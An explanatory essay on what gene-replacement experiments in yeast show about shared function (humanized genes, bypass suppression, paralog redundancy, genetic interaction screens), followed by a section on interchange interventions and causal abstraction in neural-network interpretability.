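In 2015 Aashiq Kachroo, Edward Marcotte and their team at the University of Texas at Austin published a screen of 414 essential yeast genes and their human orthologs. Researchers had swapped single genes between the two species before, but never hundreds, according to UT Austin's *Partly Human Yeast Show a Common Ancestor's Lasting Legacy* (2015). The team chose genes without obvious duplicates in either species, since a duplicate might hide the loss of the yeast gene. They ran 652 informative growth assays, removing or disabling the yeast genes in three ways. Of the human genes, 73 were toxic in the permissive condition, where the yeast gene still worked, but the team could test 66 of these after lowering their expression.

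The human gene worked in at least one type of assay for 176 of the 414 yeast genes, or 43%. Adding earlier published results brought the total to 200 of 424, or 47%, the figure that later papers usually cite. Where the team could compare their results with the earlier ones, 90% of the screen's successes agreed. But the screen found only 72% of the replacements that other laboratories had reported, so its failures are less trustworthy than its successes.

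Human genes were more likely to work when they closely resembled the yeast genes they replaced, but this pattern was clear only at the extremes, where more than 50% or less than 20% of the amino acids matched. For most pairs, which fell in between, similarity was a poor guide. A better predictor was the gene's module, meaning the pathway or complex in which its protein works. In the pathway that makes sterols (cholesterol in humans, ergosterol in yeast), 17 of 19 human genes worked. None of the 13 genes tested from three other complexes worked. Two of those complexes help start DNA replication, and the third helps proteins fold. A statistical model that combined module properties with others, such as protein length, ranked a randomly chosen working gene above a randomly chosen failing one about 82% of the time.

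The proteasome, a barrel-shaped machine that breaks down unwanted proteins, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Human genes worked for 21 of its 28 tested subunits, and the seven failures fell into two clusters of subunits that touch each other. Five of these were in one ring of the barrel, while human genes worked for every testable subunit in the neighbouring ring. Ahammed and colleagues later found something similar in the RNA exosome. Human or mouse genes could replace six of its nine core subunits, although only three of these replacements gave nearly normal growth. The subunits that neither could replace were together on one side.

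Subunits have to fit against each other, which would explain why neighbours succeed or fail together. If two neighbours have changed together in one species, neither may fit the other species' version of its partner. The 2015 study also used a simulation to explain how proteins with very different sequences can still be interchangeable. In the simulation, two proteins evolved under selection to keep binding to each other. Even after many changes, one of them could often still bind the ancestral version of its partner. Without selection for binding, this ability disappeared quickly. Evolution can therefore change much of a protein's sequence while preserving the contacts that matter for a swap.

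### Families with several human copies

Many yeast genes have several human orthologs, because the gene duplicated after the two lineages separated. The copies may have divided the original job between them, or some may have taken on new jobs. *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs reveals functional divergence* (Laurent, Garge and colleagues, 2020) tested 308 human genes from such families. Only 74 worked, but at least one human copy worked for 52 of the 130 yeast genes that could be tested, or 40%, which is not far below the 47% for genes without duplicates. Some copies worked and others failed in 34 of the 52 families, and every copy worked in only 12.

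In families with two human copies where only one worked in yeast, the working copy was the one closer in sequence to the yeast gene in 86% of cases. It also tended to be active in more human tissues. This is consistent with the 2015 result. Both copies in a family are tested as replacements for the same yeast gene, so the host's requirements are the same for each. Across unrelated genes, those requirements differ, and the differences can easily outweigh differences in sequence.

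In larger families, the best predictor of whether a human copy worked was how many of the yeast protein's interaction partners had human counterparts that interacted with that copy. Working copies also tended to be in the same part of the cell as the yeast protein, though this trend was not statistically significant. One would expect location to matter, because a protein in the wrong compartment might never come into contact with its partners, but these data are too few to confirm it.

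Garge and colleagues tested 50 human genes for the cytoskeleton, the cell's internal scaffold, and 13 worked:

| Family | Human genes that worked |
|---|---|
| Actin | 2 of 7 |
| Myosin, heavy chain | 4 of 14 |
| Septin | 4 of 13 |
| β-tubulin | 2 of 9 |
| γ-tubulin | 1 of 2 |
| Myosin light chain and α-tubulin | none |

The human septins could replace only one of the four yeast septins tested, *CDC10*. Success also depended on which version of a gene's protein was used. Human cells can build slightly different proteins from one gene by joining its coding pieces in different ways. The standard form of *SEPT6* worked, but a form from the testes with a longer tail did not. For *SEPT10*, the standard form failed and a shorter form from the uterus worked. In both cases the longer tail seems to have interfered. A result listed under a gene's name may therefore apply to only one of its proteins.

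### What growth does not measure

A human gene that keeps yeast alive may still do other parts of the yeast gene's job badly. The four human septins that restored spore formation allowed yeast to grow at close to normal rates in rich medium, but the cells were long and misshapen, and many had several nuclei because they had not divided properly. The yeast's own septins gather at the neck between a mother cell and its bud, but when Garge and colleagues fluorescently labeled one of the working human septins, they found it spread throughout the cell. They concluded that the rescue was probably partial or indirect.

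Yeast with human actin grew too, but its cells were smaller and rounder than normal. Deleting some of the yeast proteins that interact with actin produces similar cells. Garge and colleagues suggest that human actin makes the contacts yeast needs to survive, but not some of those that shape the cell.

Growth can also depend on how stressful the conditions are. In *Precise Replacement of Saccharomyces cerevisiae Proteasome Genes with Human Orthologs*, most yeast strains with one human proteasome subunit grew well at 30 °C in rich medium. But they did worse than unmodified yeast under proteotoxic stress, which fills the cell with misfolded proteins for the proteasome to clear.

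Some newer assays record how fast a culture grows, not only whether it grows. *Evolution‐guided yeast complementation reveals functional differences in human PSPH variants* did this for a human enzyme that makes the amino acid serine and shares only about 21% of its sequence with the yeast version. Measuring growth rate can reveal a partly working protein that a yes-or-no score would count as a success, but it still misses any role that does not affect growth.

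The proteasome subunit β2 is a more extreme case, because it can rescue yeast without cutting proteins, its best-known job. Yeast can survive without β2's cutting activity as long as the proteasome assembles and other subunits can cut. Normal human β2 failed in yeast, but the 2015 team searched for mutants that worked and found that changing one amino acid, serine 214 to glycine, was enough. The yeast still grew when the team added a second mutation that destroys the cutting site. The rescue therefore showed that the mutant human β2 could take its place in the yeast proteasome, but not that it cut proteins there.

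### Failures with a repairable cause

The β2 experiment also shows that a failed replacement can be weak evidence of a difference in function. A difference of one amino acid had kept the human protein from fitting, which is not enough to conclude that human and yeast β2 have different functions.

Mouse EXOSC4 could not replace yeast Rrp41 until Ahammed and colleagues attached a myc tag, a short label that researchers use to detect a protein. The tagged protein was about six times as abundant as the untagged one, so the untagged version may have failed because there was too little of it. However, the human version was as abundant as the tagged mouse protein and still failed, so the tag may have done more than raise the amount. Abundance did not explain the results for other subunits either. Mouse EXOSC5 failed although it was among the most plentiful, while tagged EXOSC4 worked although it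 was among the scarcest.

Sometimes a gene that fails in one host works in another. Kachroo and colleagues note that human PCNA, a ring-shaped protein that helps copy DNA, cannot replace its ortholog in baker's yeast but can in fission yeast. The human protein is the same in both, so its failure in baker's yeast must depend on that host or on how the experimenters expressed the gene there.

Some failures probably do reflect changes in function. *Cross‐species rescue reveals sequence requirements for a rapidly evolving intrinsically disordered region* reports tests of 16 orthologs of *RIM4*, a gene that baker's yeast needs to form spores. Four of them failed. Evolutionary distance does not fully explain the failures, because the fission yeast version worked while versions from some closer relatives did not. But orthologs from lineages that no longer form spores were less likely to work, as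 expected if natural selection had stopped preserving that function. The evidence for changed function is this pattern across species, since any one of the four failures could have had another cause.

This affects how strongly the 47% supports the ortholog-function conjecture. The figure probably underestimates how many of these human genes can do the essential part of the yeast gene's job, because some that failed would work with better expression or a small change to the protein. It may overestimate how many can do everything the yeast gene does, since a growth test misses much of what a gene does. It also applies only to essential genes without duplicates, and other genes may behave differently.

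### Replacing the partners together

If a human protein fails in yeast because it does not fit its yeast partners, adding its human partners should help. *Stepwise Humanization of the Yeast TRAPP Core Enables Functional Analysis* (Abboud, Shokohi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on TRAPP, a complex that helps cells send material to the right internal membranes. Earlier work had shown that the human subunits C3, C4 and C5 could not individually replace their yeast orthologs. This was surprising for C3, which closely resembles its ortholog, Bet3.

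Abboud and colleagues first replaced three other subunits, all of which also worked individually. They then tried C4, which failed again. C4 contains a domain (a distinct folded section) that its yeast ortholog lacks. When they cut this domain out, C4 worked. Putting a domain from the yeast protein in its place made C4 fail again, so making a human protein more like the yeast one does not always help. With the four human subunits in place, C3 finally worked.

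Other subunits behaved differently:

| Human subunit | Alone among yeast subunits | With five other human subunits |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | works | fails |
| C4, full length | fails | fails (replacing the shortened C4) |
| C5 | fails | fails |

C2 behaved in the opposite way to C3. It could replace its yeast ortholog when the rest of the complex was yeast, or when the only other human subunit was C2L, but it failed in every other combination tested. So the same two proteins can be interchangeable in one host and not in another, even when the hosts differ by only a few genes.

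To look for a cause, Abboud and colleagues placed predicted structures of the human subunits into the known structure of the yeast complex and checked for overlapping atoms. Replacing Bet3 with C3 removed an overlap with the shortened C4 but created new ones with two other subunits. This would explain why each replacement can make the next one easier or harder. However, the proteins in the models could not change shape, so the overlaps are only a rough guide to what happens in a cell.

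The strain with five human subunits grew at 30 °C but not at 25 °C or 37 °C, although the parental yeast grew at all three. So C3 could replace an essential gene, but only within a narrow range of temperatures.

Researchers have also replaced larger systems. Kachroo and colleagues note that the human pathway for making purines, which are components of DNA, works in yeast. Abboud and colleagues describe yeast that runs glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar for energy, entirely on human enzymes, and yeast with all four human core histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. Some enzymes in the glycolysis strain needed additional mutations to work at their best. The histone strains appeared only rarely, after long selection, and later mutations improved their growth. Because the histone strains changed during the experiment, their survival does not show that human histones would work equally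 well in the original yeast.

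## Can a defect be rescued, or a loss hidden, without shared function?

Yeast can sometimes survive the loss of an essential gene without a replacement. In bypass suppression, a mutation elsewhere in the genome changes the cell so that it no longer needs the gene. Such a mutant would grow in a replacement assay whether or not the added gene worked, so the more common bypass is, the less we can trust a rescue.

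In *Systematic analysis of bypass suppression of essential genes*, van Leeuwen, Pons and colleagues (2020) tested 728 of yeast's essential genes, about 70% of them, for bypass suppression. They deleted each gene from its chromosome and kept the cells alive with a temperature-sensitive allele of the gene on a plasmid. They then grew 100 to 150 million cells of each strain close to the temperature at which that allele fails. Most cells divided slowly at best, but an occasional cell with a helpful mutation grew into a colony.

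These colonies might still have relied on the weakened allele, so the team moved them to a medium where only cells that had lost the plasmid could grow. Colonies that survived had no copy of the essential gene. The team obtained such survivors for 124 genes, or 17%. *Meta-analysis of dispensable essential genes and their interactions with bypass suppressors* (Pons and van Leeuwen, 2023) later combined this result with other studies and counted 205 such genes, about 20% of those tested.

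Yeast could often do without genes for signalling or for transport into and out of the nucleus, but rarely without genes for making or breaking down proteins. The strain also mattered. When van Leeuwen and colleagues repeated ten of the rescues in yeast from an Italian winery, eight worked again, and one of the ten genes was not essential in that strain.

### Rescue by changing the rest of the cell

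The gene *CDC25* shows how a bypass can work. Its protein switches on Ras2, a signalling protein, and yeast without *CDC25* dies. Two other proteins, Ira1 and Ira2, switch Ras2 off. Van Leeuwen and colleagues sequenced survivors that lacked *CDC25* and crossed some of them to separate the mutations:

| Other mutations in yeast without *CDC25* | Growth |
|---|---|
| None | no |
| *IRA1* disabled | yes |
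| *IRA2* altered by one amino acid | no |
| *IRA1* disabled and *IRA2* altered | yes, and better than with *IRA1* disabled alone |
| *IRA2* disabled and three bases missing from *RAS2* | yes |

None of these mutations gives the cell a new way to do what Cdc25 did. Without Ira1, the cell is less able to switch Ras2 off, so any Ras2 that becomes active by itself presumably stays active longer. The missing bases in *RAS2* remove one amino acid from the protein. Mutations at the matching position in human Ras proteins often drive cancer, because they make Ras harder to switch off. The altered *RAS2* seems to have made Cdc25's job unnecessary, but a geneticist who saw only the growth might conclude that it had taken over that job.

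A cell can even recover from the loss of one part by losing a second. Yeast septins assemble into short rods, some with the protein Cdc11 at their ends and others with Shs1. The rods with Cdc11 join into straight filaments, while those with Shs1 form more elaborate structures. Yeast without *CDC11* dies, but yeast that also lacks *SHS1* can live, because shorter rods with neither protein can still form straight filaments. This rescue has no donor part that could share Cdc11's function.

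In high-copy suppression, extra copies of a different gene restore growth. One example is *suc1*, which was found during the search for *cdc2*. Experimenters often supply the extra copies on a plasmid, but cells can also gain them by accident. Almost half of the 380 surviving strains in the 2020 study had extra chromosomes, and in yeast with a single set of chromosomes, an extra one generally doubles the output of the genes on it. For example, yeast without *NTF2* survived with an additional copy of *GSP1*. The proteins encoded by these two genes work together to control traffic between the nucleus and the rest of the cell, but they are not versions of each other.

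For the nuclear pore gene *NUP116*, the study found both a possible replacement and a likely bypass. Extra *NUP100*, a paralog of *NUP116*, restored growth, and the two proteins are similar enough that Nup100 may take Nup116's place in the pore. Another strain survived because of an activating mutation in *BRL1*, which encodes a nuclear membrane protein. The growth test doesn't distinguish between the two strains, so we need to know about the proteins to suspect that the strains survive for different reasons.

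If the damaged gene still makes a weak product, the rescue may come from that product. The 2016 survey *Exploring genetic suppression interactions on a global scale*, by van Leeuwen, Pons and colleagues, found that yeast with a hypomorphic (partly working) allele often recovered after a mutation in the machinery that breaks down proteins or messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene from which the cell makes protein. Slower breakdown lets more of the faulty protein accumulate, sometimes enough to restore growth. This cannot happen if the gene is missing. A replacement assay that starts from a complete deletion is therefore more convincing than one that starts from a temperature-sensitive allele, as Lee and Nurse's did.

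How strongly a rescue links two genes also depends on the type of damage. When the essential gene was completely absent, 68% of the rescues involved a gene with a known functional relationship to it, such as membership of the same pathway or complex. When the essential gene was only partly disabled (a hypomorphic allele), the figure was 20%. A rescue from a complete deletion is therefore fairly good evidence that two genes contribute to the same process. It is much weaker evidence that they do the same job, since Ira1 and Cdc25 also belong to one process and have opposite effects. Growth alone shows that something either supplied the missing function or removed the need for it, but not which of these happened.

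A single rescue can involve both a change of circumstances and a true replacement. People with β-thalassemia have a faulty β-subunit of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. *Global analysis of suppressor mutations that rescue human genetic defects* (Ünlü, Pons and colleagues, 2023) describes how a mutation that disables the gene *BCL11A* can protect them. *BCL11A* normally represses the γ-subunit, which belongs to fetal haemoglobin. When an adult makes the γ-subunit again, it can replace the β-subunit. *BCL11A* does not carry oxygen itself, and losing it helps only because the genome already contains a gene for a suitable replacement.

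### Why losing a gene can have no visible effect

Removing the main gene may cause no visible defect when a spare is already active. Only about 1,000 of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes are essential on their own in standard laboratory conditions. Losing any one of roughly 1,000 others slows growth, and losing any one of the remaining 4,000 or so has little effect.

Redundancy is part of the explanation, and paralogs are the obvious candidates for backups. Geneticists expose a backup by deleting both genes. Two mutations are synthetically lethal if the organism survives either one alone but dies with both. Complementation crosses can also reveal defects that appear only when two mutations are combined, as in the dosage model of non-complementation, but in that model the organism keeps one normal copy of each gene.

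The yeast genes *TDH2* and *TDH3* make enzymes for the same step in the breakdown of sugar. *Active compensation for changes in TDH3 expression mediated by direct regulators* (Vande Zande, Siddiq and colleagues, 2023) reports that yeast without *TDH3* grows at about 93% to 98% of the normal rate, and that losing *TDH2* has little or no effect. Yeast without either gene grows at only 20% of the normal rate. An experimenter who deleted only *TDH2* might think that it does nothing, even though it keeps yeast without *TDH3* growing almost normally.

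Deleting two related genes does not always cause a visible defect. *Epigenetic gene regulation is controlled by distinct regulatory complexes* (2026) describes three related genes in the plant *Arabidopsis*, *TRB1*, *TRB2* and *TRB3*. Plants that lack any two of them look normal in standard conditions, but plants that lack all three are severely dwarfed and usually die early. But the three genes are not perfect substitutes. Among plants with only a single working copy of one of the genes, those left with *TRB2* flowered early, while those left with *TRB1* or *TRB3* flowered at the normal time.

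Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, compared single and double deletions and found that such spares can stay substantially redundant for about 100 million years, even though natural selection does little to preserve a gene whose loss does no harm. But paralogs do not always back each other up. *PARPAL* (2025), a database of how yeast paralogs respond to each other's loss, also describes pairs in which one protein depends on the other, often because the two bind together. Losing one of these proteins can disable both.

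A deletion can also have no visible effect because the experiment doesn't create the conditions in which the gene is needed. Yeast needs to accumulate glycerol only in surroundings such as very salty water, so a fault in glycerol production could easily go unnoticed in ordinary medium. **A part can have a function even if deleting it has no visible effect.** The lack of an effect shows only that the organism did not need the part under the test conditions, given everything else it still had.

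### What the large screens found

To look for hidden dependence systematically, geneticists compare how well a double mutant grows with how well it should grow if its two mutations act independently. They usually calculate the expected fitness by multiplying the fitnesses of the two single mutants, each measured relative to the wild type. If one mutant has a fitness of 0.8 and the other 0.7, the expected fitness of the double mutant is 0.56. A lower measured fitness is a negative interaction, and synthetic lethality is the extreme case.

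In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues reported on more than 23 million yeast double mutants. They could not delete essential genes, so they used temperature-sensitive alleles of those genes at a temperature where the cells were weakened but alive. They found about 550,000 negative interactions. About 10,000 of these were synthetic lethal pairs of individually nonessential genes, roughly ten times the number of essential genes in yeast.

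Most of these fatal pairs cannot be simple duplicates. *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels in Response to Deletion* (DeLuna, Springer and colleagues, 2010) started from 1,054 yeast genes in two-member families, which makes only 527 pairs. Unrelated genes can cover for each other if they offer different routes to the same result, even if neither could do the other's job.

Two genes can also interact negatively without backing each other up. Mutations that weaken *CDC25* are synthetically lethal with mutations that disable *RAS2*, although Cdc25 acts by switching Ras2 on. The two mutations damage the same signal at successive steps, and the cell can survive either one but not both. Costanzo and colleagues therefore compared each gene's whole list of interactions. Genes whose proteins work in the same complex or pathway tend to interact with the same other genes, so similar lists are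 better evidence of shared function than a single lethal combination.

Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, extended the search to three genes. They crossed more than 150 double mutants with an array of 1,182 single mutants, which gave almost 200,000 triple mutants. In 3,196 cases, the triple mutant grew worse than expected from the single and double mutants. In about two thirds of these cases, the third mutation worsened a defect that the other two already caused. The remaining cases revealed connections that no double mutant had shown.

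The three-gene effects were on average about 25% weaker than two-gene effects. But yeast has 2,000 times as many possible triples as pairs, and Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that it has on the order of 100 times as many negative interactions among triples as among pairs. Fewer than 20% of yeast genes are essential individually, but they estimate that the smallest workable genome would need more than 70% of the genes once pairs are taken into account. With triples included as well, yeast might need almost all its genes to grow without a serious defect.

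These counts depend partly on the arithmetic. Write $f_i$ for the fitness of a single mutant and $f_{ij}$ for that of a double mutant. Kuzmin and colleagues score a pair by the difference $\varepsilon_{ij} = f_{ij} - f_i f_j$ and predict the fitness of a triple mutant as

$$f_i f_j f_k + \varepsilon_{ij} f_k + \varepsilon_{ik} f_j + \varepsilon_{jk} f_i.$$

In *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025) object that this mixes two scales, because it multiplies fitness values but uses subtraction to measure departures from the product. They use ratios throughout, which gives the prediction $f_{ij} f_{ik} f_{jk} / (f_i f_j f_k)$.

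Suppose each single mutant grows normally, each double mutant has a fitness of 0.8, and the triple mutant has a fitness of 0.45. The first formula predicts $1 - 3 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, so the triple mutant is fitter than expected. The second predicts $0.8^3 = 0.512$, so it is less fit than expected. For pairs, the two methods always agree on whether an interaction is positive or negative. For triples, Chitra and colleagues found that switching to ratios reversed the sign of 12% of 7,957 interactions from the yeast screens and added nearly 500 negative ones. The correction strengthens the case for widespread hidden dependence but makes any single entry in the original list less certain.

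### Was the backup already working?

A backup gene can hide a loss in two ways. In passive redundancy, its normal activity is enough to cover the loss. In active compensation, its activity changes in response to the loss, for example because the cell makes more of its protein. Something similar seems to happen in language models, where later components can partly make up for one that an experimenter removes.

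The green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* seems to compensate actively for the loss of a tubulin gene. It uses two proteins, α-tubulin and β-tubulin, to build the flagella it swims with, and it has two genes for each protein. Kato-Minoura, Ogiwara and colleagues (2020), in *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii tubulin-gene disruptants for efficient isolation of strains bearing tubulin mutations*, studied strains in which an inserted piece of DNA had silenced one of the four genes. In three of the four strains where they measured messenger RNA precisely, messenger RNA from the remaining gene of the pair was about twice as abundant as in the wild type. Tubulin protein levels were normal in all the strains they checked, including one that had lost a gene from each pair. These strains also regrew their flagella normally after the researchers removed them.

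Most of the disrupted strains grew at nearly the normal rate, but the strains differed in sensitivity to drugs that attack tubulin. Kato-Minoura and colleagues therefore warn that the two genes in a pair may not have exactly the same function. Since the proteins are identical, any difference in function probably comes from how the cell regulates the genes, although unnoticed mutations elsewhere could also explain the drug results.

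The spare genes had also made tubulin hard to study, because a normal copy can mask a mutation in the other copy. Researchers had previously reported only five tubulin mutations in this alga. Starting mostly from strains with just one gene of each type, Kato-Minoura and colleagues found 14 different mutations that make the alga resistant to drugs. Two were already known, and both gave slightly stronger resistance in the new strains, which had no normal tubulin to dilute the effect.

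DeLuna and colleagues looked for active compensation more widely. They fluorescently labeled one protein of a yeast paralog pair and compared its level in cells with and without the other gene, grown in the same well. Of 202 proteins, 23 became more abundant when their paralog was missing, typically by a factor of 1.7. Almost all the increases occurred in pairs where losing both genes harmed growth. In a nitrogen-poor medium, about half of these pairs showed an increase, so the other half apparently compensated for the missing gene without a measurable increase.

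The response depended on need. Lys20, an enzyme that makes the amino acid lysine, became more abundant when its paralog was missing, but not if the medium contained lysine. Two enzymes for making glycerol responded only in salty medium. A researcher who measured a backup in conditions where the cell didn't need it could therefore mistake active compensation for passive redundancy.

Active compensation may also be much rarer in other organisms. *Homoeolog expression in polyploid wheat mutants shows limited transcriptional compensation* (2025) examined wheat, which carries several matching copies of many genes because its ancestors' genomes combined. When a mutation cut short the protein from one copy, the other copies became more active in only 2.5% to 3.3% of cases. They became more active about as often after mutations that leave the protein unchanged, so these few cases may not have been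 responses to the loss.

Increased activity in a related gene does not prove compensation either. Vande Zande and colleagues found that yeast makes more *TDH2* messenger RNA as *TDH3* activity falls, and less when *TDH3* is overactive. But genes for neighbouring steps of sugar breakdown also became more active, as did an artificial gene for a fluorescent protein controlled by the *TDH3* promoter. The fluorescent protein cannot break down sugar, and it increased because its gene had the same control region as *TDH3*. The cell therefore seems to be adjusting the whole pathway rather than activating a particular substitute.

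To tell passive redundancy from active compensation, researchers first have to measure the backup gene's activity with and without the main gene. If that activity changes, they must also remove the main gene while holding the backup at its normal level. If the organism stays healthy, the backup's normal activity was enough. If a defect appears that was absent when the backup could respond, the response was needed to prevent it.

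Vande Zande and colleagues carried out part of this test. The protein Gcr1 activates both *TDH2* and *TDH3* by binding to their promoters. When the team damaged the Gcr1 binding sites in a copy of the *TDH2* promoter, deleting *TDH3* no longer caused a comparable increase in that promoter's activity. This shows how the increase happens, but not how much the cell relies on it, because the damaged promoter controlled only a fluorescent protein and the cell's own *TDH2* could still respond. Putting the damaged promoter in front of *TDH2* would not settle this, because the promoter was already weaker than normal before *TDH3* was deleted. A decisive experiment would need a promoter that keeps *TDH2* at its usual level whether or not *TDH3* is deleted.

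## What does an interchange intervention in a neural network test?

An interchange intervention replaces a chosen activation with the value it takes on a different input. If the output changes, the activation affects the output, which is a weak result by itself. The experiment is much more informative if the experimenter predicts the new output beforehand.

### A network that adds three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the procedure with a network that takes three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two numbers and then add the third. Suppose the network does the same, and that a location $L$ (a group of neurons, say) stores $a+b$. The experimenter can test this with a base input of (1, 2, 3) and a source input of (4, 5, 6):

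1. Run the network on the source and save the activation at $L$. If the hypothesis is right, this activation stands for 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the network on the base. Without any intervention, it would output 6.
3. When this run reaches $L$, overwrite the activation there with the saved one, and let the rest of the network continue as usual.
4. Read the output and compare it with the prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

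An output of 12 would fit the hypothesis, but it would also fit others. If $L$ stored $b+c$, the swap would bring in 11, and adding the base's 1 would again give 12. The trouble is that each source number is exactly 3 larger than the matching base number. A source of (4, 7, 9) avoids this:

| What $L$ stores | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
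| $a$ | 9 | 9 |
| $b$ | 9 | 11 |
| $c$ | 9 | 12 |
| $a+b$ | 12 | 14 |
| $a+c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 17 |
| $a+b+c$ | 15 | 20 |

It also helps to include swaps that should have no effect. With a source of (2, 1, 9), all three numbers differ from the base, but $a+b$ is still 3, so the output should stay at 6. If the output changes, $L$ carries something besides $a+b$ that later layers use.

Researchers can also look for $a+b$ with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from an activation. But a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, whereas a swap detects only what affects the output. Geiger and colleagues point out that the activation at $L$ might even correlate with $c$ without passing on any information about $c$ that affects the output.

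### Scoring many swaps

One swap proves little, so researchers run many and count how often the prediction comes true. Write $N_{L \leftarrow s}(x)$ for the network's output on base $x$ when $L$ has its value from source $s$. Write $A_{V \leftarrow s}(x)$ for the output of the proposed algorithm when its variable $V$ (here $a+b$) has its value from $s$. For a set $D$ of base-source pairs, interchange intervention accuracy is

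$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N_{L \leftarrow s}(x) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(x)\,\right],$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

The network described at the start, which reports whether two inputs are both true, always answered correctly but failed some swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the IIA of a similar network. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, there were 32 swaps. Six gave the wrong output, so the IIA was 81.25%.

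Only eight of the 32 swaps should change the answer, so that score is less impressive than it may sound. If the swapped locations had no effect on the output, the network would still match the algorithm in the other 24 cases, for an IIA of 75%. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what score swaps with no effect would get.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the three-number test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model they trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. They searched every layer for each of the seven quantities in the table above. Up to layer 4, they could swap $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately with high accuracy, but by layer 11 they could do this only with the total.

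In the middle layers, $a+b$ scored better than $a+c$ or $b+c$, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and cannot use $c$ while it processes $b$. But $a+b$ did not score perfectly at any layer, so the network does not seem to have a stage at which it has added only the first two numbers on every input. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs.

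The total had perfect IIA in every layer, even the early ones, where the network had not yet added anything. A swap that transfers all three numbers also transfers their total, just as transferring two words also transfers the relation between them. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis trivial because it is always accurate and explains nothing about how the network adds.

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of, say, 70% is ambiguous, because the algorithm could be a mostly correct description of the network or a thoroughly misleading one. One suggestion is to find the inputs on which a hypothesis holds, then look for a second hypothesis that covers others. In a logic task, some individual hypotheses held perfectly on at most half of the inputs, but a combination of them covered 75%.

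### What it means to implement an algorithm

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define more strictly what these experiments are meant to establish. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The algorithm is the high-level model, with a few meaningful variables such as $a+b$, and the network is the low-level model, with a variable for every neuron.

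An alignment map connects the two. It assigns each high-level variable its own group of neurons and translates the activations of that group into values of the variable. It can leave some neurons out. The network implements the algorithm under this map if two procedures always give the same result. One is to intervene on the network, let it run, and translate its final state into the algorithm's terms. The other is to translate the intervention first and carry it out in the algorithm. In symbols,

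$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)},$$

where $N_i$ is the state of the network after intervention $i$, $\tau$ translates states, and $\omega$ translates interventions. The equation has to hold for every intervention that the map covers, including those that set several variables at once from different sources.

A small network can meet this demanding standard. In one of the paper's examples, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand in which each half of the first hidden layer handles one pair. With three possible shapes in four places, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ordered base-source pairs for each of the two comparisons. Swapping both comparisons at once, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations.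 The network and the algorithm agreed in all of them. A language model has too many possible swaps to run them all, so its IIA has to be estimated from a sample.

The translation between activations and values is partly a matter of definition. Researchers run the same input through the network and the algorithm, and take the activation at $L$ to stand for the value the variable has on that input. In the adding network, the activation from (4, 5, 6) stands for 9 because 4 + 5 = 9, and the swaps test whether the network uses it as 9. The translation therefore covers only activations that some input produces. If an experimenter inserted a vector halfway between the activations for 9 and 10, the theory would make no prediction.

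### Learning where a variable is stored

In the rotated network described at the start, the researchers knew which axes to swap along because they had chosen the rotation. For trained networks, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation.

The experimenter chooses a layer and a number of dimensions, $k$. DAS then looks for $k$ perpendicular directions in the layer's activations that behave like the variable. If $h_x$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, and the columns of the matrix $R$ are the $k$ directions, the swapped activation is

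$$h = h_x + R\,(R^{\top} h_s - R^{\top} h_x).$$

The result matches the source along those directions and the base along all others. The network continues from $h$, and DAS compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. DAS then adjusts $R$ slightly to make the predicted output more likely, keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeats this over many pairs.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on the paired comparison task, with random vectors in place of shapes, and then applied DAS, which found directions for both comparisons in the first layer with an IIA of 1.00. The best IIA from searching over groups of individual neurons was 0.60, and guessing gives 0.50. They found almost no information about the identity of the first object in the directions for the first comparison (an IIA of 0.51). The network seems to have stored the result of the comparison rather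 than the objects themselves.

These scores may be somewhat too high, because they come from the same data that DAS used to learn the rotation. DAS could also raise the IIA of networks with random weights, but only when their hidden layer was far larger than the input. A flexible enough search can therefore find a good alignment in a network that has learned no algorithm, and several different alignments can pass the same test.

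A more recent experiment reduces this worry for one model. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They used DAS to look in the prompt's last token for the starting month and the number of months to add. Just before the MLP in layer 18, the IIA for each was above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the answer could be swapped instead. This suggests that the MLP combines the starting month and the number of months.

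Questions about weekdays, questions about hours and plain addition all gave the same pattern, so Feucht and colleagues tried swapping signals between tasks. When they inserted the signal from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", which is month 14 if the count wraps around at 12. This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself. In the other direction, the signal from "six months after August" made the model answer an addition prompt with 14. Such swaps gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers, so the signal must carry the sum before the model converts it to a month.

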